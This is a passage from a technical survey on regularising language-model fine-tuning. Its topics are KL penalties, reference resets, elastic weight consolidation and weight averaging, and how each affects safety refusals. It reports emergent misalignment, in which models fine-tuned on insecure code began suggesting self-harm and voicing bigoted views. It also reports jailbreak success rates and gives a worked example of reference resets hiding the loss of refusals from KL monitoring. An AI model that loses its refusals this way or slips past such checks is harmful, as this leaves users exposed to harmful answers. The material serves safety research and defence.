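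DPO instead slows down because each pair's gradient shrinks as the model learns to favour the preferred answer. The gradient has the weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$, where $m$ is how much training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, relative to the reference. This weight is 0.5 at the start and, with $\beta=0.05$, falls to 0.12 when $m=40$. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2024) argues that the loss surface also becomes flatter, which makes early mistakes hard to reverse. In one common mistake, DPO lowers the probability of both the preferred and rejected answers, and the lost probability goes to answers that appear nowhere in the training data.

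Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* that Ziegler and colleagues, who applied RLHF to language models in 2019, adjusted $\beta$ during training. They chose a target KL divergence from the reference, then raised $\beta$ when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% per update. This keeps the total divergence near the target, but a target that is too small holds back training.

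### Moving the reference in DPO

Gorbatovski and colleagues instead let the reference follow the model, in a method they call TR-DPO. The letters stand for "trust region", a region within which an optimiser may move before someone redraws it. A soft update mixes the model's weights into the reference after every training step. A hard update copies them over every $\tau$ steps:

$$\text{soft: }\ \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}},\qquad\text{hard: }\ \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow\theta.$$

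A hard update returns $m$ to zero and the weight on each pair to 0.5. With soft updates, the reference can follow the model closely. At $\alpha=0.6$, one of their preferred settings, the initial checkpoint's share of the reference falls to about 0.01% after ten steps. For hard updates on a dialogue dataset of 160,800 pairs, they preferred $\tau=512$. One pass through that dataset takes about 1,256 steps, so the reference changes only twice.

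They first tried both update rules on a toy problem with nine possible sequences and one preference pair. DPO moved probability to the seven sequences outside the pair, and both rules reduced this shift. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model and scored it on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a baseline's. The length-corrected win rate was 18.2% with DPO, 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard updates. When they started from the stronger instruction-tuned Llama, the gain was only two or three points.

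Results on smaller Pythia models were mixed. On dialogue, soft updates beat DPO 42% to 32% at 2.8 billion parameters but lost 35% to 41% at 6.9 billion. Updating too often hurt performance. With a hard update every 64 steps, the 2.8-billion-parameter model lost to DPO 30% to 51%.

At the same KL divergence from the SFT checkpoint, models with an updated reference scored higher than models with a fixed one, and their quality began to fall later. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that distance from the SFT checkpoint is not harmful in itself. However, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) later found little benefit from updating the reference. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they compared DPO and TR-DPO on summarisation with four models, and the two methods' win rates were within two points of each other for every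 model.

### Resets in reinforcement learning

Elastic Reset (Ackermann et al., 2023) resets the model instead of the reference. It keeps a running average of the model's weights. At regular intervals, it replaces the model with that average and restarts the average from the initial checkpoint. Each reset therefore undoes part of the model's recent movement, whereas the resets now common in reinforcement learning leave the model unchanged and make it the new reference.

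Liu and colleagues used this second kind of reset. They trained in eight stages on about 136,000 problems. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they reset the reference and the optimiser's state (its running record of recent gradients). The final model beat the starting one by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

Those gains don't show how much the resets contributed, because later stages also added new data, a penalty for answers that never ended, more samples per prompt and a longer context window. Part of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format. The second stage gives better evidence because its setup differed from the first only in the reset. Validation scores kept improving during that stage, whereas extending the first stage without a reset led to a sharp drop on competitive programming. The reset changed both the reference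 and the optimiser state, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

### Resets and a falling β

If every stage reaches its optimum, resetting the reference is equivalent to lowering $\beta$. Ackermann and colleagues show this by applying the formula for the optimal model $k$ times:

$$\pi_k(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{k-1}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the initial model, and $k$ stages at $\beta$ produce the same model as a single stage at $\beta/k$. In the summarisation runs, a model trained with resets at $\beta=0.3$ and one trained without them at $\beta=0.06$ did reach similar proxy rewards after the matching number of resets. But the model trained with resets scored clearly higher on the gold model, which again stood in for human judgement. Lowering $\beta$ in steps during training helped, though less than resetting.

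In their explanation, the gradient grows and the proxy reward climbs after each reset. If training continues after the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the model settles where small changes to its weights barely affect the reward. The reward model was more accurate on the answers such models give. Resets improved the win rate of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62% to 78%, compared with 69% for a model almost three times its size trained without resets. Two other models also improved, and the fourth did not.

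The advantage did not extend to a general instruction-following task. Resets and an ordinary KL penalty performed almost equally well for the two smaller models, and for a three-billion-parameter model the penalty scored 53% and resets 49%. Penalising the squared size of the gradient directly, with no KL term, reached 59%. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that this method could fail because a reward model can be wrong over a wide, flat region, where a small gradient would be misleading.

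### One penalty for the initial and current models

He and colleagues keep the initial model in the objective while also letting the reference move. With $\pi_0$ for the initial model, $\pi_t$ for the current one and $A(y)$ for how far an answer's reward exceeds the average, they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[A(y)]-\beta\big(\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+(1-\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\big).$$

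Because both KL terms average over the same distribution $\pi$, their logarithms combine, and the two penalties act like one penalty toward a reference proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$. The optimum multiplies this blend by $e^{A/\beta}$. To approach it, they sample answers from the current model and fine-tune on them, giving each answer the weight

$$\left(\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)^{\alpha}e^{A(y)/\beta},$$

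with an upper cap. An answer therefore counts for more if it has a high reward, and for less if the current model already gives it much more often than the initial one did.

The blend has an advantage over full resets that follows from the formula. Suppose every round reaches its optimum and the reward gap $g$ between two answers stays the same. If $L_t$ is their log-odds after round $t$, then

$$L_{t+1}=\alpha L_0+(1-\alpha)L_t+\frac{g}{\beta},$$

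which settles at $L_0+g/(\alpha\beta)$. The total movement is the same as under a fixed penalty of strength $\alpha\beta$ toward the initial model. With $\alpha=0$, as in a full reset after each round, the log-odds grow by $g/\beta$ every time and never settle.

In tests on a seven-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the new method's answers to the initial model's 92% of the time, compared with 85% for GRPO. Most of the difference came from summarisation (98% against 83%). The two methods were almost equal on harmlessness (85.8% against 85.5%). When He and colleagues set $\alpha$ to zero, answers became needlessly long, and 8% of them lacked the end-of-answer marker.

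### Training without a reference

RLHF uses a reference mainly because the reward model is unreliable on unfamiliar answers. A program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs code against tests, doesn't have this weakness. Two open recipes from 2025, DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, therefore use such checks to train reasoning models without a KL penalty. According to Liu and colleagues, DAPO and similar work argue that models naturally move away from their starting point when they learn long chains of reasoning.

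In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments on grade-school mathematics, the results depended heavily on the reward. They trained two small Qwen models, once with an exact check of the final answer and once with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as the judge. The judge was given the correct solution but could still accept wrong answers. The table gives accuracy on test questions.

| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
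| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact check, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Exact check, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| AI judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| AI judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When an exact check scored the answers, the KL penalty was useless or harmful. When the judge scored them, removing the penalty left the larger model far worse than before training. The smaller model produced answers full of extra brackets and invented tags, which the judge scored highly. However, $\beta$ was not tuned for these runs. Its value of 0.05 was 500 times the one in the NVIDIA work, so a weaker penalty might have done less harm under the exact check.

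The main argument for keeping a small penalty even with checkable rewards is that it helps preserve entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are. GRPO learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, so it learns nothing if the answers are all alike. Liu and colleagues found that without a penalty, entropy fell sharply early in training and stayed low. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, only delayed the fall. A penalty of 0.0001 reduced the fall, but so did DAPO's rule that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster and a bonus for varied outputs. Liu and colleagues kept the penalty alongside DAPO's rule because the penalty also made training more stable.

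They add that arguments for removing the penalty often concern base models. Their own run started from a model that could already reason coherently, so the starting point was more worth preserving.

Several large training runs now omit the penalty. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement and that the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. Ackermann and colleagues, however, list Kimi K2 among the models trained with the penalty, and give GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as examples without it. When Lambert and colleagues trained TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, they found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so their final recipe sets $\beta$ to zero.

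These developers still constrain training, but they do so by limiting the mismatch between the version of the model that generates an agent's actions and the version being trained. An agent may take twenty or more turns on a task, and the generation software can differ numerically from the training software or run slightly older weights. According to Lambert, this mismatch now breaks runs more often than drift from the initial model does. In the TMax work, instability was absent below five turns and grew beyond ten. Newer methods therefore ignore tokens on which the two versions disagree too much. This keeps each update stable without limiting the total drift over many updates.

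### Staying close without a penalty

Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, even with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, stayed closer to it and forgot less than SFT. They trained dozens of models with each method, varying the settings, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning new skills and keeping old ones. The same pattern appeared in a seven-billion-parameter robot model that learned to pick up a can.

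To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small task with many equally correct solutions. They first trained a network to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as a correct answer for an image of an even one. They then trained it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Each SFT run used one arbitrary set of correct labels, whereas reinforcement learning could reach any correct solution. Two different sets of labels gave different trade-offs between learning the digits and forgetting the clothing, but all the results lay on one curve when forgetting was plotted against forward KL on the new task.

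Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which correct labels were closest to the starting model's own outputs. A model trained with SFT on those labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting. Both results indicate that the benefit comes from the training answers, and that any method using answers close to the starting model's own could share it. Shenfeld and colleagues then tested four objectives and found that the difference came from training on the model's own answers, rather than from using wrong answers as negative examples, as another group had proposed.

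*Retaining by Doing* also finds an advantage for reinforcement learning but gives KL divergence a weaker role, because in some cases a model with a larger divergence forgot less. It estimated KL from only 100 examples, which may have added noise. SFT on answers from reinforcement learning again reduced forgetting.

During reinforcement learning, a model can also forget parts of the task it is training on. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks individual test prompts during GRPO training and finds some that the model learned to solve and later could not. Replaying earlier successful answers preserved more of the problems that the model could solve at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model can therefore shift little on average and still get worse on particular prompts, possibly including ones it used to refuse. The six language benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues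 used to measure forgetting cover common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and coding, but not refusals.

### Ten small steps from a tested checkpoint

Resets pose a problem for safety testing. Suppose the last safety-tested checkpoint gives a harmful answer to a request one time in 1,000, and the reward model mistakenly scores that answer 0.1 higher than a refusal. With $\beta=0.1$, each round of training multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by $e$, about 2.7. If the developer resets the reference after every round, the optimal model changes as follows.

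| Round | Harmful answers | KL from the current reference | KL from the tested checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.007 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 13% | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 52% | 0.12 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 96% | 0.03 | 6.4 |

With the tested checkpoint as a permanent reference, the model would have stopped at 0.27%. When the reference is updated instead, no round moves the model more than 0.13 nats from its current reference, and the ten steps add up to 0.48 nats, yet the final model is 6.4 nats from the tested checkpoint. This is possible because KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, can be larger between two endpoints than the sum of the steps between them. A developer who watched only the divergence from the current reference would see it falling by the tenth round, when almost every answer is harmful.

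A blended reference like that of He and colleagues would limit the drift, but the limit depends on $\alpha$. In this example, harmful answers would level off at 0.7% with $\alpha=0.5$ and at 96% with $\alpha=0.1$. A developer who resets the reference can still keep the tested checkpoint for comparison, measure KL divergence from it on prompts the model should refuse, and repeat the safety tests before each reset.

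Ordinary monitoring may not be enough to catch a loss of safety when the reference is reset. The validation set in the NVIDIA run covered mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and a logic puzzle, so the scores that prompted the resets would not have shown a loss of refusals. Gorbatovski and colleagues did test safety, but only on finished models, not after each change of reference. GPT-4 rated their updated-reference models as less harmful than DPO's on 150 provocative prompts. But deliberate attacks broke all nine Llama models they tested, whether the reference was fixed or updated. One automated method succeeded on 100% of its prompts, and the best single template from another succeeded on 94% to 99%. These attacks succeeded too often to detect a loss of safety caused by updating the reference.

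## Pulling the weights back: elastic weight consolidation and averaging

Developers normally compute the KL penalty on the training prompts. If those are all mathematics problems, the penalty doesn't measure changes in how the model answers questions about poisons. Pulling the weights toward the reference checkpoint can protect behaviour that the new prompts don't test, since the model uses the same weights for every prompt. But some weights affect the old behaviour far more than others, and the developer has to find out which.

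### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derives each weight's importance from Bayes' rule. Suppose training on task A ended at the weights $\theta^*$, and the network now has to learn task B. Then

$$\log p(\theta\mid A,B)=\log p(B\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid A)+\text{constant}.$$

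The first term on the right is minus the loss on B. The second is the posterior after task A, meaning how plausible each setting of the weights is given A's data. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues replace it with a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on $\theta^*$. The logarithm of a Gaussian is a downward parabola:

$$\log p(\theta\mid A)\approx\text{constant}-\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}(\theta_i-\theta^*_i)(\theta_j-\theta^*_j).$$

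Here $H$ describes how sharply the loss on A curves around $\theta^*$. For a model with a billion weights, $H$ has a billion billion entries, so EWC keeps only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight and ignores interactions between weights. It then replaces the curvature with the Fisher information, which agrees with it near a minimum and can be computed from gradients alone.

To estimate a weight's Fisher value $F_i$, a developer samples the trained network's own answers to inputs from A and averages the squared slopes of their log-probabilities. Training on B minimises

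$$L(\theta)=L_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_iF_i(\theta_i-\theta^*_i)^2.$$

If $L_B$ is an average over examples, Bayes' rule, taken literally, sets $\lambda$ to the number of examples in A divided by the number in B. In practice, developers tune $\lambda$. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring on each weight, which is stiffer for weights that matter more to A.

For a small weight change $\delta$, the KL divergence from the old model is about $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. The EWC penalty is therefore roughly $\lambda$ times this divergence on the old task's inputs, except that it ignores interactions between weights.

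### An example with two weights

Suppose two weights start at 0, where the old task left them. The new task's loss is lowest when both equal 1, and it has a curvature of 1 in each direction. With $\lambda=1$, training minimises $\tfrac12(\theta_i-1)^2+\tfrac12F_i\theta_i^2$ for each weight, so

$$\theta_i=\frac{1}{1+F_i}.$$

If the Fisher values are 10 and 0.1, the weights end at 0.09 and 0.91. The important weight barely moves, and the unimportant one goes nearly all the way. A uniform pull has to treat them alike:

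| Pull | Final weights | Rise in old-task loss | Remaining new-task loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1, 1 | 5.05 | 0 |
| Uniform, strength 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.26 | 0.25 |
| Uniform, strength 6.8 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| EWC, $\lambda=1$ | 0.09, 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

At equal damage to the old task, EWC removes 58% of the new task's initial loss of 1, and the uniform pull only 24%.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed order for each task. Without a pull, the network forgot the first task as it learned the second. A uniform pull preserved much more of the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task and still remembered the first. They also trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn, with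 each game's score capped at human level, for a maximum total of 10. Ordinary training never got the total above 1. With EWC the agent learned several games, though it did worse than ten separate networks would have.

These older results come from networks that are tiny by current standards. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work on two digit-recognition benchmarks, in a paper with the same title as the original, and again found much less forgetting and slightly slower learning of new tasks.

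### A uniform pull toward the starting weights

Ordinary weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the weights, pulls them toward zero. During fine-tuning this can pull them away from the pretrained model. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, proposed moving the centre of the penalty to the starting weights $\theta_0$:

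$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2.$$

They call this L2-SP, for "starting point". It is EWC with every Fisher value set to the same number. They took image classifiers trained on large general datasets and fine-tuned them on smaller datasets of objects, indoor scenes and dog breeds. Every penalty centred on the starting weights beat ordinary weight decay. They also tested a Fisher-weighted version but recommended L2-SP.

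This seems to conflict with Kirkpatrick and colleagues' finding that a uniform pull blocked learning, but the tasks differed. Li and colleagues had little data on new tasks that could reuse the pretrained features, so the pull mainly guarded against overfitting. Kirkpatrick and colleagues scrambled the pixels, which requires much larger changes to the network. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) supports this explanation. In its experiments, L2-SP beat weight decay on a dataset similar to the pretraining data and lost to it on datasets chosen to be different.

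More recent papers on language models often dismiss both penalties. In *RAFT*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) object that the penalties ignore what the model does and are resource-intensive at scale. The first objection fits L2-SP better than EWC, because EWC's Fisher values measure how changes to the weights affect the model's outputs, though only for small changes. EWC does need extra memory, since it stores a reference value and a Fisher value for every weight.

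### Averaging as a pull after training

A developer can also train without any pull and move the weights back afterwards:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{new}}.$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the newly trained model, and $\alpha=0$ gives the reference. Values above 1 would push the model past $\theta_{\mathrm{new}}$ and away from the reference, and negative values would subtract the weight change.

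If the new task's loss has the same curvature $a$ in every direction, averaging gives exactly the model that L2-SP would have given with a pull of $a(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. In the two-weight example, averaging therefore has the same weakness as the uniform pull. With averaging, though, the developer can try many values of $\alpha$ without retraining. In real networks, the average can also outperform both of the models that went into it, which the example doesn't capture.

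Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, demonstrated this with WiSE-FT, the best-known version of the method. They worked mainly with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Training only CLIP's final layer on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76% to 85%, but its average accuracy on five altered versions, such as sketches or objects in unusual scenes, fell from 73% to 72%. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights improved accuracy over earlier methods by 4 to 6 points on the altered images and by 1.6 points on ImageNet. They recommend $\alpha=0.5$ when the developer knows nothing about the images the model will be used on.

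*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to SFT on reasoning problems. Early SFT checkpoints give more varied answers, while late ones are more often right on the first attempt. The averaged weights had both strengths, and reinforcement learning from them reached higher accuracy with less data than from an early or late checkpoint.

### Reducing the capability cost of RLHF

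RLHF often makes a model worse at tasks that the reward doesn't cover, a loss known as the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured this loss in a three-billion-parameter model trained to be helpful and harmless. As the reward rose, the model got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension.

They compared averaging the weights from before and after RLHF with early stopping, uniform pulls on the weights, a penalty on changed outputs and LoRA (which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model). Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and retained ability than nearly all of these methods, and it clearly beat a KL penalty at three strengths. The strongest alternative was replay, which mixes old training data into the new. Even with four times as much pretraining data as RLHF data, replay beat averaging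 only on reading comprehension. The replayed text covered about 0.03% of the pretraining set, so it probably missed many of the abilities worth keeping.

Lin and colleagues attribute the success of averaging to the features the two models use. If the models use different features for similar tasks, the averaged model can use both sets, which are less likely to fail together. Averaging should help most in the early layers, where very different tasks share basic features such as word meanings. When the researchers averaged only the first eight of 26 layers, both the reward and the language scores improved.

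They then let the mixing weight differ between the early, middle and late layers, with a mean of $\alpha=0.2$, so that on average 80% of each weight came from the model before RLHF. For Zephyr-7B-β, an open model trained with DPO, this raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3% and the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. The gains are small, but the model evidently lost none of its measured helpfulness when only a fifth of the weight change was kept on average.

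### Weight-averaged rewarded policies

WARP ("weight averaged rewarded policies") averages weights at three points in RLHF. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) used it to train Google's seven-billion-parameter Gemma model.

During reinforcement learning, they use a moving average of the model's weights as the reference in the KL penalty. This is a much slower version of Gorbatovski and colleagues' soft update, with only 1% of the model's weights mixed in at each step. The SFT checkpoint's share of the reference falls to 37% after 100 steps and to about 0.004% after 1,000. If the model moves at a steady speed, the reference stays 99 steps behind it, so the penalty limits how fast the model moves more than how far it goes. With a fixed reference and $\beta=0.1$, the reward soon stopped rising. With no penalty ($\beta=0$), it rose quickly, but the KL divergence passed 200 within about 1,000 steps.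 The moving reference allowed higher rewards than a fixed one and gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) has since applied moving-average references to newer reinforcement-learning methods.

The second step merges two or more such runs, which differ only in the order of their prompts. The weight changes from two runs are almost at right angles, so a plain average is 71% as long as either one and partly undoes the training. Ramé and colleagues instead interpolate along an arc, which preserves the length. This gave higher rewards and a slightly higher KL divergence than the plain average.

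Finally, they average the merged model with the runs' starting checkpoint, usually keeping 30% of the change. This reduces KL divergence proportionally more than it reduces reward. The quadratic approximation suggests why, since keeping 30% of the change should leave about 9% of the KL divergence, while a reward that grows linearly would keep 30% of its gain. The averaged models also had higher rewards than training checkpoints with the same KL divergence, which the approximation alone doesn't explain.

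The result becomes the starting point for another round. Raters compared the models side by side with Mixtral, a larger open model, on a scale where 0.5 means "slightly better". The score was 0.07 with the moving reference alone, 0.13 after one round of WARP and 0.18 after three. Further rounds didn't help. The third-round model scored 66.8% on grade-school mathematics, against 55.6% for Google's own release of the same model, but the two had different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. Three rounds took 46,000 training steps, compared with 9,000 for one ordinary run.

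### Merging to preserve safety

All of this work concerned capabilities or reward, and its reference was a checkpoint from before RLHF. The situation is reversed when someone fine-tunes a safe model, because the reference already refuses harmful requests and the new training may weaken those refusals.

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of averaging in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*. They fine-tuned instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on harmless data for reasoning, medical advice, coding and tool use. Every fine-tuned model complied with more harmful requests than its original did. Averaging the weights of the two models often brought compliance back close to the original level, with little or no loss of the new skill. Weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) helped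 only slightly. Averaging needs no safety data, but the averaged model can inherit any unsafe behaviour the original still has.

*SafeMERGE* (2025) changes only the layers where safety has degraded, merging each with the matching layer of a separately trained safe model. It gave a better balance of safety and task performance than other defences on four language models. The safe model requires some extra training, but a developer can reuse it for many tasks.

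Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compare EWC, merging and replay most directly, in *Unforgotten Safety*. They first trained Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter base model from 2023, on 10,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned it on harmless mathematics problems, film reviews or code. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests the model answers, averaged over three test sets.

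| Method | Attack success: mathematics | Reviews | Code | Task score: mathematics | Reviews | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8% | 95.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8% | 92.2% | 8.5% |
| Merging (MagMax) | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 22.8% | 90.4% | 14.6% |
| Replay (DER) | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 94.4% | 18.9% |

EWC was too weak to protect refusals during the mathematics training and too strong to let the model learn code. Tuning $\lambda$ for each dataset might narrow the gap between EWC and replay, but replay did well on all three datasets with safety examples equal to only 5% of the task data. EWC needs such examples too, because the developer must have data on the old behaviour to estimate the Fisher values.

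For each weight, MagMax compares the total change from the base model after safety training with the total after later fine-tuning, and keeps whichever is larger in absolute value instead of averaging them. If safety training raised a weight by 0.5 and later training brought it back to 0.1 above the base, MagMax restores the 0.5. If later training took it to 0.6 below the base, MagMax keeps that harmful change. It then multiplies all the selected changes by a scaling factor, and a factor below 1 also shrinks the safety changes.

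Harmful examples in the fine-tuning data make the problem harder. Alssum and colleagues ran a second experiment with 10% harmful examples but left out EWC and MagMax, which had made worse trade-offs on harmless data. They also tested SafeLoRA, which derives a safety direction from the difference between an aligned model and its pre-alignment checkpoint. SafeLoRA reduced attack success from 77% to 24% on the mathematics data but only from 78% to 72% on the reviews. With replay, the rates were 2% and 6%, respectively. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that constraining only the weights or only the activations can't prevent the loss of safety, and proposes constraining both.

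### Fisher values from the wrong data

EWC protects only the weights whose estimated Fisher values are high. Suppose the developer in the two-weight example estimates these values on unrepresentative inputs and gets 0.1 and 10 instead of 10 and 0.1. The weights then end at 0.91 and 0.09, and the old-task loss rises by 4.13. That is 50 times the rise with correct values and not far below the 5.05 rise with no pull. Fisher values computed on ordinary conversations would be low for any weight that matters only when the model refuses, so EWC would let that weight move almost freely.

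The data therefore have to match the behaviour the developer wants to keep. *Act on What You See* (2026) applies EWC to a robot that first learned to move considerately around people and then to slow down or stop before collisions. EWC protects the considerate behaviour while the robot learns the new safety task, so the Fisher values come from frames of safe situations.

Even with the right data, Fisher values can be misleading if the model is very confident. If a model refuses a request with probability $p$, and we treat the log-odds of refusal as a single weight, that weight's Fisher value is $p(1-p)$, which is only 0.001 at $p=0.999$. With $\lambda=1$, EWC's quadratic penalty for lowering the refusal probability from there to 50% is 0.024. The actual KL divergence, with the reference first, is 0.69, nearly 30 times as much, and EWC's penalty gets even smaller as the original refusal becomes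 more reliable.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found evidence of the same kind of error in a network trained on a single Atari game. They added noise to the weights only in directions that, according to the Fisher information, should not affect the output. This noise lowered the score as much as noise scaled according to the inverse of the Fisher values. They concluded that EWC was overconfident about which weights were unimportant.

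### Models that averaging cannot combine

Averaging depends on linear mode connectivity, which a fine-tuned model and its reference usually have because they share all of pretraining. Wortsman and colleagues note that averaging all the layers of two networks with no shared training typically gives a model no better than a randomly initialised one. Long or aggressive fine-tuning could still break the connectivity between a model and its reference.

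Good task performance at every point on the line doesn't guarantee that the model will still refuse harmful requests at every point. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes earlier work on "safety basins", regions of weights where a model stays safe, with an abrupt collapse in safety at the edges. If a fine-tuned model lies outside its basin, a small step back toward the reference may restore none of its safety, while a slightly larger step may restore nearly all of it. The collapse may not always be so sharp, since Farn and colleagues found smooth trade-offs as they varied the mixing weight, but a developer should still test refusals at the exact mixture they plan to release.

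### Averaging with a checkpoint from before safety training

The same formula can restore refusals or remove them, depending on the reference. Suppose a model answered a harmful request 73% of the time before safety training and 0.7% afterwards, which are log-odds of 1 and −5. If log-odds change in a straight line with the weights, averaging with the earlier checkpoint gives:

| Share of the safety-trained model ($\alpha$) | Harmful answers |
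| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 0.8 | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 31% |
| 0.2 | 45% |

The last two rows use the mixing weights that Ramé and colleagues and Lin and colleagues favour for recovering capabilities. Real networks may lose less than this. Lin and colleagues found that $\alpha=0.2$ did not reduce alignment performance, and their training data included harmlessness. But a rise in harmful answers from 0.7% to 3% would barely change an average reward, and their test on Zephyr measured helpfulness and language skills, not refusals.

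A developer can avoid the danger by averaging only with checkpoints that have already had safety training, as Farn and colleagues did. But those checkpoints can't restore abilities the model lost because of safety training, and recovering such abilities is the main reason for using an earlier checkpoint.

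## Keeping a safe model safe during later fine-tuning

Farn and colleagues found that averaging can repair some of the damage that later fine-tuning does to a safe model. A company that sells fine-tuning through an API can also try to prevent the damage, because it controls the training objective even though customers supply the data.

Fine-tuning can make a safe model harmful even when the data doesn't look dangerous. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models to answer ordinary coding requests with code that had hidden security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but also began to suggest self-harm and express racist and sexist views in reply to questions unrelated to code. Broad harmful behaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples is called emergent misalignment.

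Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues found it in every model they tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They built new datasets to induce it more reliably, which probably explains part of the difference. Small details of the data also affect the results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a difference in answer length accounted for most of the near-immediate cure that a few good examples seemed to produce.

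The simplest defence is to stop fine-tuning early. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, and early stopping avoided misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of the task performance. This requires testing for misalignment at intermediate checkpoints. The other defences change the objective or the data.

### Pulling outputs or activations toward the aligned model

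Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five defences that an API provider could use. Two of them are pull terms. The first adds a KL penalty to the ordinary fine-tuning loss $L_{\text{new}}$:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta,\theta_0),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the aligned model. In RLHF, the penalty compares the two models on answers that the model in training has just written. Here it compares their predictions at each token of the customer's own examples. It costs little memory with LoRA, because switching off the added weights turns the model back into the reference.

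The second pull term, LDIFS, acts on activations. Mukhoti and colleagues proposed it in 2024 to keep fine-tuning from erasing concepts that a model had already learned. It replaces the KL term with

$$\lambda\,\|h_\theta-h_{\theta_0}\|_2^2,$$

where $h$ joins together the activations at every token position. Kaczér and colleagues used every fifth layer to save memory.

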